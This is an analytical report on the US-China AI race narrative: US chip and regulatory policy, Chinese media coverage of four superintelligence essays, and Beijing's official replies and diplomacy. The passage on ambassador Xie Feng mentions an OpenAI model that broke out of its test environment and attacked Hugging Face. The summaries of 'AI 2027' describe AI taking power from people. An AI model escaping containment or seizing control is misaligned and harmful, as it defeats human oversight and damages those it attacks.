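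In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That vote shows that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, exaggerated when she told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The China argument was more successful with the president, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

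The essayists did not necessarily want these policies. Amodei publicly opposed the ban on state regulation, and Aschenbrenner wanted the government to impose much tighter security on AI labs. Lobbyists could use the fear of a Chinese victory without accepting the rest of either man's argument.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports the journalism centre where Lu works. The same foundation funded RAND, the Georgetown centre and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Lu names the foundation and all three recipients in describing who appears to have shaped Biden's policy. Hashim, one of Lu's co-authors, edits Transformer. These ties don't make the account wrong, but they mean Transformer isn't an outside observer of how these organisations influenced policy.

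### Racing while selling chips

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. The plan declared a race for "global dominance" in its first line and called for removing regulations, building data centres faster, exporting American AI and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

In the same month the administration said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. It had blocked those sales in April. In December Trump went further and allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies' search for profits abroad, and argues that the old consensus, which put security ahead of sales, was breaking down.

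Officials who supported selling chips to China said they too wanted to beat it. David Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. To him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. Selling chips to China brings in money and keeps a rival dependent if AGI is far off, but it could help China win if AGI is near. The administration's policy therefore makes sense for a rivalry between states but not for a race to superintelligence.

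Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China and Trump's officials allowed them, yet both could say they were trying to win. The wish to beat China therefore cannot explain why the policy changed. Company lobbying, trade talks and disagreement about AGI are better explanations. USCC's 2025 report notes that chip restrictions had become a bargaining tool in trade negotiations. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes American factions competing over one decision after another, and warns against reading the Action Plan as a settled strategy.

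The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a winner-takes-all view of AI that has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. Many of them do talk that way, but the chip sales suggest that the view has less influence on their decisions. The government's diplomacy is similarly mixed. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. At about the same time, Transformer cited a report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents.

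### What race messages do to voters

Politicians may also adopt the race narrative because voters respond to it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 as "Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends". They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The first article called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

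Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated.

The article calling for investment had little effect. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by about a quarter. With three articles and two statements, there were six possible effects, so the one clear result could be partly luck. But it gives some support to the idea that warning people about the dangers of a race makes them less willing to join one.

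The experiment provides less evidence about the race narrative itself, because even the people who read no article had heard that a race was beginning. To measure the claim's effect, researchers would need a group that had not heard it. They would also need to study officials, who hear the argument for years from advisers and lobbyists and may react differently from a voter who reads one article.

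### Which policies depend on the essays?

A policy is better evidence of the essays' influence if it came after them and would make little sense to someone who thought superintelligence was fanciful. Few of Washington's policies meet both conditions.

| Policy | Date | Probable role of the essays published since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad chip controls | October 2022 | None, though some officials already had similar ideas |
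| Proposed AGI programme | November 2024 | Plausible influence, but no direct evidence |
| Worldwide chip rule | January 2025; withdrawn in May | Perhaps some support for a policy already in preparation |
| Ban on state AI laws | Passed by the House in May 2025; removed by the Senate | At most a borrowed justification; Amodei opposed it |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Similar language, but mostly older commercial and security goals |
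| H20 and H200 sales | July and December 2025 | None; the essayists wanted to keep advanced chips from China |

The proposed AGI programme is the best candidate for a change due to the race claim, but there is no public sign that Congress has created it. The other policies would appeal to an official who cared only about weapons, exports or economic growth. The essays may still have made it easier to defend existing controls or harder to propose restraint, though there would be little evidence of proposals that people were afraid to make. Some decisions may also be secret.

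Critics of the race narrative have a stronger case if they include people who made the claim before 2024. Schmidt's commission warned Washington about China's AI plans in 2021, and some people behind the chip controls apparently feared losing a race to AGI. But many officials also wanted to limit China's military power, and the controls might have passed for that reason alone.

The essays and official slogans could still matter in Beijing even if they changed little in Washington, because Chinese officials can read the first line of the Action Plan but can't easily tell how many US officials believe it.

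## How the essays were reported to Chinese readers

An American essay could alarm Beijing without changing anything in Washington, but only if people in China read it or heard about it. Many heard about the essays of 2024 to 2026, but the Chinese articles about them mostly described the approach of superintelligence. They contained little about a race with the United States or the danger that some of the essayists saw in the Chinese government.

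### Sixty-one articles on four texts

The best evidence comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), which the online magazine AI Frontiers published in May. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who had learned written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 articles, posts and discussion threads from mainland China about "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". He recorded whether each item took a position on the essay it discussed and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China.

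"AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" drew more than 20 articles each, "Situational Awareness" drew 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy" drew only six. Most articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff puts total readership at probably over a million for the first two texts and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. These figures are based on view counts, so someone who opened five articles would count five times. Some of the interest also had little to do with AI policy. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it appeared because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making large profits.

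The best articles came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat that each have millions of followers and whose posts other sites often reprint. Financial outlets such as Sina Finance and the Chinese service Wall Street News covered all four texts. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. The state played little part, though The Paper, a state-run news site, carried articles on two of the texts, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

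Of the 61 sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essay they described. Duff calls this serious and sympathetic engagement. The day after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", AI Era gave its followers an earnest summary and described him as "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known advocates of keeping advanced chips from China. But a summary that takes no position is not necessarily sympathetic, and an account that depends on clicks has an incentive to make a forecast sound gripping. In its headline on "AI 2027", AI Era announced a "doomsday timeline" in which people become NPCs, the background characters of a video game.

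### What the articles left out

Only 43 per cent of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, and nearly all of those did so in passing. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for "The Adolescence of Technology". If each article covered a single text, roughly a dozen articles on "AI 2027" and four on Amodei's essay mentioned the competition, as did about ten of the 19 on the other two texts.

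The numbers are so small that a few articles could change the percentages a good deal, but the gap between 60 and 18 percent is wide enough to need explaining. It probably comes partly from how the texts are structured. The race drives the plot of "AI 2027", so a summary without it loses much of the story. Amodei discusses many dangers, so a summary can skip the passages on China without seeming incomplete. Those passages are also riskier to print because his essay, unlike "AI 2027", names the CCP as the actor most likely to seize power with AI.

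Some of the changes are small. One outlet summarised Amodei's section on AI as a tool for seizing power but did not name the government he had in mind. A Chinese recruitment firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of the essay that kept the general discussion of authoritarian misuse but left out the paragraph singling out the CCP.

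The 43 per cent measures a different omission from the one in these examples. An article can report the race without criticising the Party, or describe AI-enabled dictatorship without mentioning the United States. Most readers of the Chinese coverage would not have read about the race, and some who read about tyranny would not have learned that Amodei was writing about their own government.

An earlier, more detailed survey of the coverage of "AI 2027" found much the same. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, posted on the forum LessWrong by jeanne_ and eeeee on 30 April 2025, described nine items, mostly from the first few days after the forecast came out. Five of them discussed the race, which is close to Duff's 60 per cent.

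The items differed in where they appeared. AI Era's article, whose timeline didn't mention China, ran on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper within a day or so. The most faithful retelling, which included stolen models and Taiwan, appeared on a site for programmers under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" and had 24 views two weeks later. A personal blog gave a full account of the race but called China "East Big". Its author used a platform that is hard to run from inside China, so he may not live there.

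Zhihu was the large exception. A thread there on "AI 2027" had more than 155,000 views, and people who had evidently read the original argued about chip controls and China's role as the villain. Several objected to what they saw as hostility to China. Some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy, and a few wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. Because one of the most viewed discussions was also one of the frankest, counting articles understates how many people encountered the race narrative.

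Chinese commentators can also mention the rivalry in a mainstream outlet. Weijin Research's *When AI Hype Outran the Money* (2026) is the English version of a commentary that ran on Sina in July 2026, when Aschenbrenner's fund was losing a lot of money. It credits him with connecting computing power, electricity, national security and competition with China, but faults him for presenting uncertain forecasts as a geopolitical emergency. It also calls his essay, in effect, marketing for the fund. The firm adapted the English text for foreign readers, so the wording of the Chinese original may differ in places.

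### Caution, orders or taste?

There are three plausible explanations for the missing passages, and each could be true of different articles. Writers may have censored themselves, because they can lose their accounts, or worse, for a post that offends the authorities. Editors may have told them what to cut, with or without instructions from the state. Or readers may care more about what AI will do next year than about diplomacy.

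Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of the decisions. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some articles discussed China openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered everyone to avoid the subject. He adds that readers' tastes probably influenced the editors. Taste could also help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" got so little attention, since it is mostly about deterrence between states, which is a dry subject. But deterrence is also a sensitive subject, so caution could help explain it too.

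The translations are stronger evidence of censorship than the summaries. A writer who condenses a long essay to a page has to cut most of it, and may leave out geopolitics simply because it bores his readers. Taste is a poor explanation when an editor prints nearly the whole essay but removes one paragraph about the Communist Party, or changes "CCP" to "large state entities", because the cut saves little space and the substitution doesn't make the text livelier. Self-censorship and an editor's order explain both changes equally well, and nobody outside the newsroom can tell which it was.

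Copying may account for some of the rest. jeanne_ and eeeee noticed that several Chinese items described "AI 2027" as 76 pages long when it has 71, and concluded that the writers were borrowing from each other. A writer who took the timeline from AI Era would have repeated its omissions without deciding anything about China. If many writers did this, the 61 articles reflect far fewer than 61 separate decisions, and one cautious editor at a popular account could have shaped what many readers saw.

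Gaps are not always a sign of censorship. Someone posted part of a three-hour interview with two "AI 2027" authors on the video site Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles. The clip stopped before the sections on the race with China and on AI systems with harmful goals. jeanne_ and eeeee suspected an editorial preference for safer subjects, and they found no later instalments on the same account. But the clip was the first 46 minutes of the interview, so the uploader may just have grown tired of subtitling.

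### Would censorship be a warning sign?

"AI 2027" imagines Chinese AI betraying the Party, and one of its endings includes an uprising in China. jeanne_ and eeeee were surprised that the website opened in China without special software. They reasoned that censors mainly go after material that could mobilise crowds, and that few people were reading the website.

They proposed watching for signs that China's leaders had come to see AGI as a matter of national security. In that case, the leaders would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a contest with the United States. They would also allow less variety in what Chinese writers said about AGI and publish an official position on China's own abilities and aims. If none of this happened, AGI was perhaps not yet a security priority. The test would be useful because outsiders can check whether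 a website loads much more easily than they can find out what the leadership thinks.

One difficulty is that censors can be slow. A commenter under *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* pointed out that China blocks sites by adding them to a list, and that even popular new sites often stay open for months. An obscure forecast might never be added. But when Duff published, "AI 2027" had been online for more than a year and Aschenbrenner's essay for almost two, and both still seemed to be unblocked. Slow censorship is a weaker explanation after that long, though obscurity may still be a good one.

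Censors could also become stricter for reasons unrelated to a race. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, Chinese officials who promote AI as a source of economic growth may be silencing people who are gloomy about it. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. If censors removed "AI 2027" from the Chinese internet, they might do so because it frightens people about a technology the government wants them to use.

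It would also be a mistake to infer from the open websites that the government doesn't take superintelligence seriously. A government that did might be glad for its engineers to read foreign forecasts, and could keep its own plans private while the public discussed the subject freely. The open websites and the variety of the coverage are some evidence against a campaign to control the subject, but poor evidence about what leaders intend. Duff takes them only as a sign that the state had no settled story about transformative AI by May 2026.

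### How a foreign idea becomes a Chinese rule

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that China's AI rules did not come only from the top. If he is right, a million views could matter to the race argument. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. President Xi Jinping's priorities and the Party's ideology then determine whether officials see it as a problem, and of what kind. Next, scholars, journalists, scientists and companies argue about solutions in the "world of ideas". Finally, the ministries compete over the drafting. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers, and Xi mostly sets the direction without settling the details.

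In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces two rules back from their final wording. The first, on recommendation algorithms, began as an attempt to control what news people saw. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, drawing on the work of Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps set routes and times that put riders in danger. The article spread very widely and caused an outcry, and within a year the government had added protections for such workers to the draft rules. In the second case, officials were worried about deepfakes, and the technology company Tencent popularised the blander term "deep synthesis", which ended up in the regulation's title.

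Chinese scholars, reporters, companies and state media also brought foreign ideas into these debates. They studied New York City's algorithm transparency requirements and a deepfake made by BuzzFeed News, and adapted what they found useful. Duff suggests that essays on superintelligence could enter Chinese debates the same way. Writers for AI Era and Synced might persuade officials, or senior staff at Chinese AI companies, that AGI is close and may be hard to control.

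Sheehan's evidence is about regulation, though, and most of it concerns the Cyberspace Administration of China, which mainly regulates online content. He thinks the debate was unusually open because the questions were technical and new, so no ministry had decades of interests to defend. There is almost no room for public debate on the most sensitive subjects, such as Taiwan. A proposal to race the United States to superintelligence would be much closer in sensitivity to Taiwan than to delivery routes. Ideas about safety testing should therefore pass through the funnel more easily than ideas about American intentions, and the editing of the essays fits that pattern.

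Unlike the essays, the magazine article also described harm that was already happening to Chinese workers, and the public demanded a remedy. Nothing similar followed the articles on superintelligence. Sheehan treats the number of mentions in state newspapers as a rough guide to the Party's interest in a subject, and by that measure two texts on The Paper's website suggest very little interest. The 863 Program began with a private letter to Deng Xiaoping rather than with public debate.

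There is better evidence that Western warnings about safety have reached China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the way China's AI community discussed safety had changed significantly over two years, after leading Western scientists had been warning of catastrophe for much longer. The essays cannot have caused most of that change, because the report came out in August 2024, only two months after "Situational Awareness" and before the other three texts.

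How far China shares Western concerns about AI safety is disputed. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a policy document that promises safe AI may be about censorship or leaks. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, cautions against assuming that China and the West now worry about the same things. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference found a similar ambiguity in reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. The motive could be fear of AI that pursues harmful goals or a wish to keep technology at home.

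### A forecast without an enemy

The self-fulfilling argument depends partly on which parts of the essays reached Chinese readers. In the assurance game, Beijing might start to race because it came to doubt American restraint or to fear for its own rule. The passages about beating China and containing the CCP are the most likely to raise either worry, and the Chinese coverage often left them out. For example, someone who read Amodei's essay only in the Wall Street News translation would have missed the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat.

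The rest of the forecast could still make people hurry. If superintelligence is two years away and will do a century's research in a decade, a Chinese company or ministry might want it regardless of Washington's plans. That raises the value of winning, which can be enough to make racing the better choice in the game. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats his remark as a sign of how the Party-state thinks. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Wu could have said this to attract customers and investors without being afraid of anyone.

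A reader could also infer the rivalry that the coverage left out. AI Era's timeline for "AI 2027" omitted China but kept the successive generations of AI that arrive through 2027, ending with one that takes power from people. The companies in the news for building such systems were mostly American, so a Chinese official who believed the timeline could conclude on his own that the United States might build them first. He would also know about the chip controls, which Chinese readers could follow in the ordinary news.

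The editing may even have made the forecast more persuasive. On Zhihu, readers who saw the whole of "AI 2027" had a reason to dismiss it as American propaganda. One commenter on LessWrong thought its talk of stolen models would put Chinese readers off, because it offended their pride in an industry that had just produced DeepSeek. By cutting the theft and the villain, editors removed the best excuse for ignoring the rest. Some of the hostile language that critics of the race narrative tend to blame for the damage in China may have limited that damage, by keeping Chinese readers from believing the forecast at all.

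Whether the milder version encourages or discourages a race depends on what readers remembered. Many of the articles also conveyed the danger of losing control of AI, which makes a race less attractive to both sides. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front had already gone over a cliff. Duff thinks such coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced AI without knowing the risk, and he takes it as a reason for Western authors to keep writing. His study shows that the warning was available to Chinese developers, but it did not test whether anyone changed their plans after reading it.

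### What public articles cannot show

A search made months after an essay appeared will find only the articles still online. If censors or nervous editors deleted the frankest ones, the search will find too few that mention China, and the writers will look more cautious than they were. Discussions in private chat groups leave no public trace. View counts don't distinguish a student from a vice-minister, though the vice-minister matters far more to whether an essay affects Chinese policy.

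The people who influence China's AI policy may not need Chinese summaries. Many of the early articles on "AI 2027" linked to the original, and Chinese AI researchers read and publish in English. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, whom Sheehan lists among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI rules, joined a panel on the dangers of AI that US Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026. Advisers like Xue can hear the whole American argument directly, including what Wall Street News left out.

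Chinese news agencies and research institutes also write restricted reports for officials, partly to tell them things the press cannot print. An analyst reporting on "The Adolescence of Technology" would have no reason to hide that the chief executive of a leading American AI company ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears, and would probably begin with it. The private reports could therefore emphasize his view of the CCP as a threat while public coverage of the same essay omits it.

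## How Chinese officials and state media answer the race claim

In 2026, Chinese officials answered the race claim publicly at press briefings, in the Party's newspapers, in an interview with an American magazine and at three summits with President Trump. Their internal discussions of American AI plans are secret, and their public answers are a poor guide to what they believe. But the answers show which American statements officials chose to address, what they accused Americans of wanting, and what they were willing to agree to in writing.

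### Whose words count for what

Xi Jinping's statements are the most authoritative because officials below him can't contradict them, but for the same reason he keeps them cautious and general. The state news agency Xinhua publishes an official account of each of his meetings with foreign leaders. These accounts show what Beijing will commit to in public, and anything left out can be as significant as the text itself.

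Foreign Ministry spokespeople repeat approved positions, and on AI they may know little beyond them. On 8 October 2026 a Bloomberg reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning when the new US-China dialogue on AI would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wall Street News, she suggested asking the department in charge, so the ministry apparently doesn't run the talks, even though it speaks for China on AI.

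Official newspapers differ in rank and audience. *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's main newspaper, and *Science and Technology Daily* belongs to the science ministry. *Global Times*, a more combative paper in the *People's Daily* group, publishes an English edition for foreigners. An article in that edition is evidence of what the authorities are happy for foreigners to read, but not necessarily of what the leadership believes.

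Scholars at state universities and institutes sometimes advise ministries, so they may reveal reasoning that a spokesperson would not. They can also be more hopeful. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". But when a state newspaper quotes a scholar, its editors have chosen both whom to quote and which words to print. Commentary by people without an official post is mainly evidence of what the censors will tolerate.

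### A race without a winner

On 5 June 2026 Mao Ning responded to what *Global Times* called Western hype about AI rivalry. She said that major countries should not own AI and that it should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to *AI should not be owned by major countries* (Global Times, 2026). She pointed to China's proposals for governing AI, including a new international organisation.

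Less than three weeks earlier, her colleague Guo Jiakun had called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two statements are in tension, but both are useful to Beijing. Guo's presents China as an equal of the United States, while Mao's appeals to the smaller countries whose support China is seeking.

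Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, came closest to accepting the word "race". He told *Newsweek* in September that the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle". He urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, and asked for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) also recounts his favourite example of openness, in which an open Chinese model helped to stop an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

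Xie therefore doesn't dispute that the two countries compete, only that one of them has to win. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for a similar reason, but it wants a large American lead, whereas Xie wants Washington to stop withholding its technology from China. That would suit China, which has fewer advanced chips.

The ministry returned to the theme on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles", China News Service reported in Chinese. Amodei's entente strategy would do both, though Mao did not mention him or his essay.

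In each of these replies, Chinese officials or state media complain about exclusion from chips, alliances and closed models, but do not accuse the United States of trying to build superintelligence to overpower China. A government that saw an ordinary, if bitter, rivalry between states could have given the same replies.

### The claim as a sales pitch

Of the essays published from 2024 to 2026, Anthropic's "2028" drew the most direct reply. Four weeks after it appeared, *Science and Technology Daily* published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) in English. The article calls "2028" closer to lobbying than to research and notes that Anthropic had been advertising for "geopolitical analysts" at up to $295,000 a year.

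Its reporters think that Anthropic wants to belittle Chinese companies, get Washington to hold them back, and sell more abroad with the government's help. They attribute this to Anthropic's high prices. According to one analysis they cite, producing 50 million tokens of text with Anthropic's models costs two to three times as much as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. They advise Anthropic to charge less.

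Much of this is plausible, and American critics have made similar accusations. But a company can profit from a true claim, so Anthropic's motives don't show whether China relies on smuggled chips or distillation, as the company alleges. The reporters put "distillation" in quotation marks and don't address the evidence. They also leave out the paper's warnings about automated repression and about AI that improves itself. They present a dispute over who will dominate the world as one over market share. The science ministry might see it that way. It might also be the only version a state newspaper could print, since Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay similarly left out the Communist Party.

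Commentators writing for readers in China had made a more interesting argument that spring, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. The company had objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies from adversary countries. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, surveys reactions on Chinese social media and in official and semi-official outlets.

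Much of the commentary was gleeful. Anthropic had warned Washington about Chinese AI more loudly than almost anyone, and Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Now his own company faced restrictions on national security grounds. Several commentators traced this to AI companies' habit of telling the government that their technology is vital to national security, in the hope of winning contracts and friendly rules. In their account, the more firmly officials believe this, the stronger the case for state control of the technology, and the harder it is for a company that has made the claim to refuse the armed forces.

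This is close to what securitisation theory would predict about how American talk becomes American policy. Critics of the race narrative usually worry about its effect on relations with China, while these commentators thought it had backfired on the company. Their example doesn't prove the point, however. If the Pentagon wanted AI for weapons, it might have demanded full access from any supplier, even one that had never mentioned China.

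Some commentators argued that AI had become so essential to intelligence and targeting that no company could keep its safeguards against the demands of the state. They cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. A Chinese officer who accepted this reasoning would expect the American military to get whatever American labs built, regardless of what the labs' executives said about ethics.

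The Atlantic Council cautions that Beijing has an interest in making American AI governance look chaotic and American military AI look dangerous. The survey also gives no count of the articles that took each view, so the darker view could be common or rare.

### When Americans propose to slow down

In January, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development. In September he called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Trump disagreed, saying on 13 September that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

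The day after Amodei made his proposal, Guo Jiakun deplored "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", although Chinese officials should have welcomed the proposal if they were afraid of an American dash for superintelligence. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, explains why they didn't. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, and he also wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

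*Global Times* went further ten days later, in an article that the Russian outlet Sputnik republished. The experts it quoted said that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse, because their huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming lead. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) also quotes Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, who said Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

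Ma treats the offer of restraint as worthless. If officials in Beijing agree with him, the most prominent American call for a slowdown did not raise their estimate of the probability that the United States will show restraint (*p* in the assurance game), and may have lowered it.

The experts have some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei did ask for measures that would hold China back. But someone who feared both losing control of AI and living under Chinese dominance would sincerely propose exactly what he did. Like Acheson's defence of NATO in 1949, the experts' argument also leaves the other side no way to show good faith, because it treats both racing and slowing down by Americans as proof of a wish to dominate.

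It is unclear how far the experts speak for anyone in government, because they are specialists in trade and telecoms whom a newspaper picked for an article aimed at foreigners. The foreign-policy scholar in Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University, was more measured. He thought fear of China catching up was crowding safety out of American policy, and he warned against using AI rules to lock in an existing lead.

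### "Never allow"

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, made the most belligerent statement. At a conference in Penang, Malaysia, in early September, he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He expected open Chinese models to undercut American dominance. He also suggested that China's hold on rare earths, which many weapons need, could limit the American military's use of AI.

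The headline of ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) attributes the warning to China. But Gao is a think-tank executive who does not speak for the government, and no minister or spokesperson said anything as blunt in that autumn's exchanges. An American reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake Gao's speech for a threat from Beijing.

His remark still matters because it accepts part of the race narrative. Gao assumes that the United States seeks dominance and that dominance is possible. But he talks about denying it to everyone rather than concluding that China must get there first. This resembles the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though the free software and mineral exports he proposes are milder than the sabotage they foresee. The military AI he has in mind is the kind used in drones and missiles.

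Other commentators sounded more smug than frightened. In July, after news broke that the US and China would hold talks on AI, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were saying Trump had asked for the talks because he feared China was pulling ahead. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. People who believe China is pulling ahead have little reason to panic about an American lead, although state media would have reason to project confidence either way.

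### What the two governments agreed

While spokespeople and newspapers traded these accusations, officials were negotiating. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. The trade delegations discussed AI around 20 September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

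Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together.

The two announcements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and wanted to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead. The White House said both sides had agreed to this (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump's phrase covers all AI, so the "SI Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense.

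The American and Chinese accounts differed more after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's Chinese account does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control.

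| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue, September | Agreed; next round by November | Agreed; next round in November |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| What to call the technology, September | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; Xi wants AI under human control |

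Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. "Always under human control" could include weapons, and he had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Beijing hasn't publicly endorsed the wider promise, so nobody can hold it to that promise. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by late November how the promise would work.

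The September agreements are firmer but lack detail. Bessent said in early November that the channel should let either side warn the other quickly of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent had announced a week earlier that work on a new round of the dialogue was under way, but neither he, in his remarks after Shenzhen, nor Xinhua, in its account, said that the round had taken place.

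American actions that month were less friendly than the diplomacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the limits covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says Bessent also argued in the same interview that American labs must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

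A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would give more weight to the chip limits, which reduce American companies' sales, than to talks that required no sacrifice. The talks still matter, since messages between leaders can sometimes keep the peace in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A government that believed the United States was months from overpowering it would probably want more from a summit than a hotline with no announced staff.

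### Alarm, or a message for foreigners?

Most of these replies reached foreign audiences first. Xie spoke to *Newsweek*, Gao spoke in Malaysia, and the articles in *Global Times* and *Science and Technology Daily* were in English. Chinese texts written for domestic readers should read differently if the replies were only public relations. If the replies expressed alarm about superintelligence, some domestic text should warn that the United States might use it to overpower China and say how China should respond.

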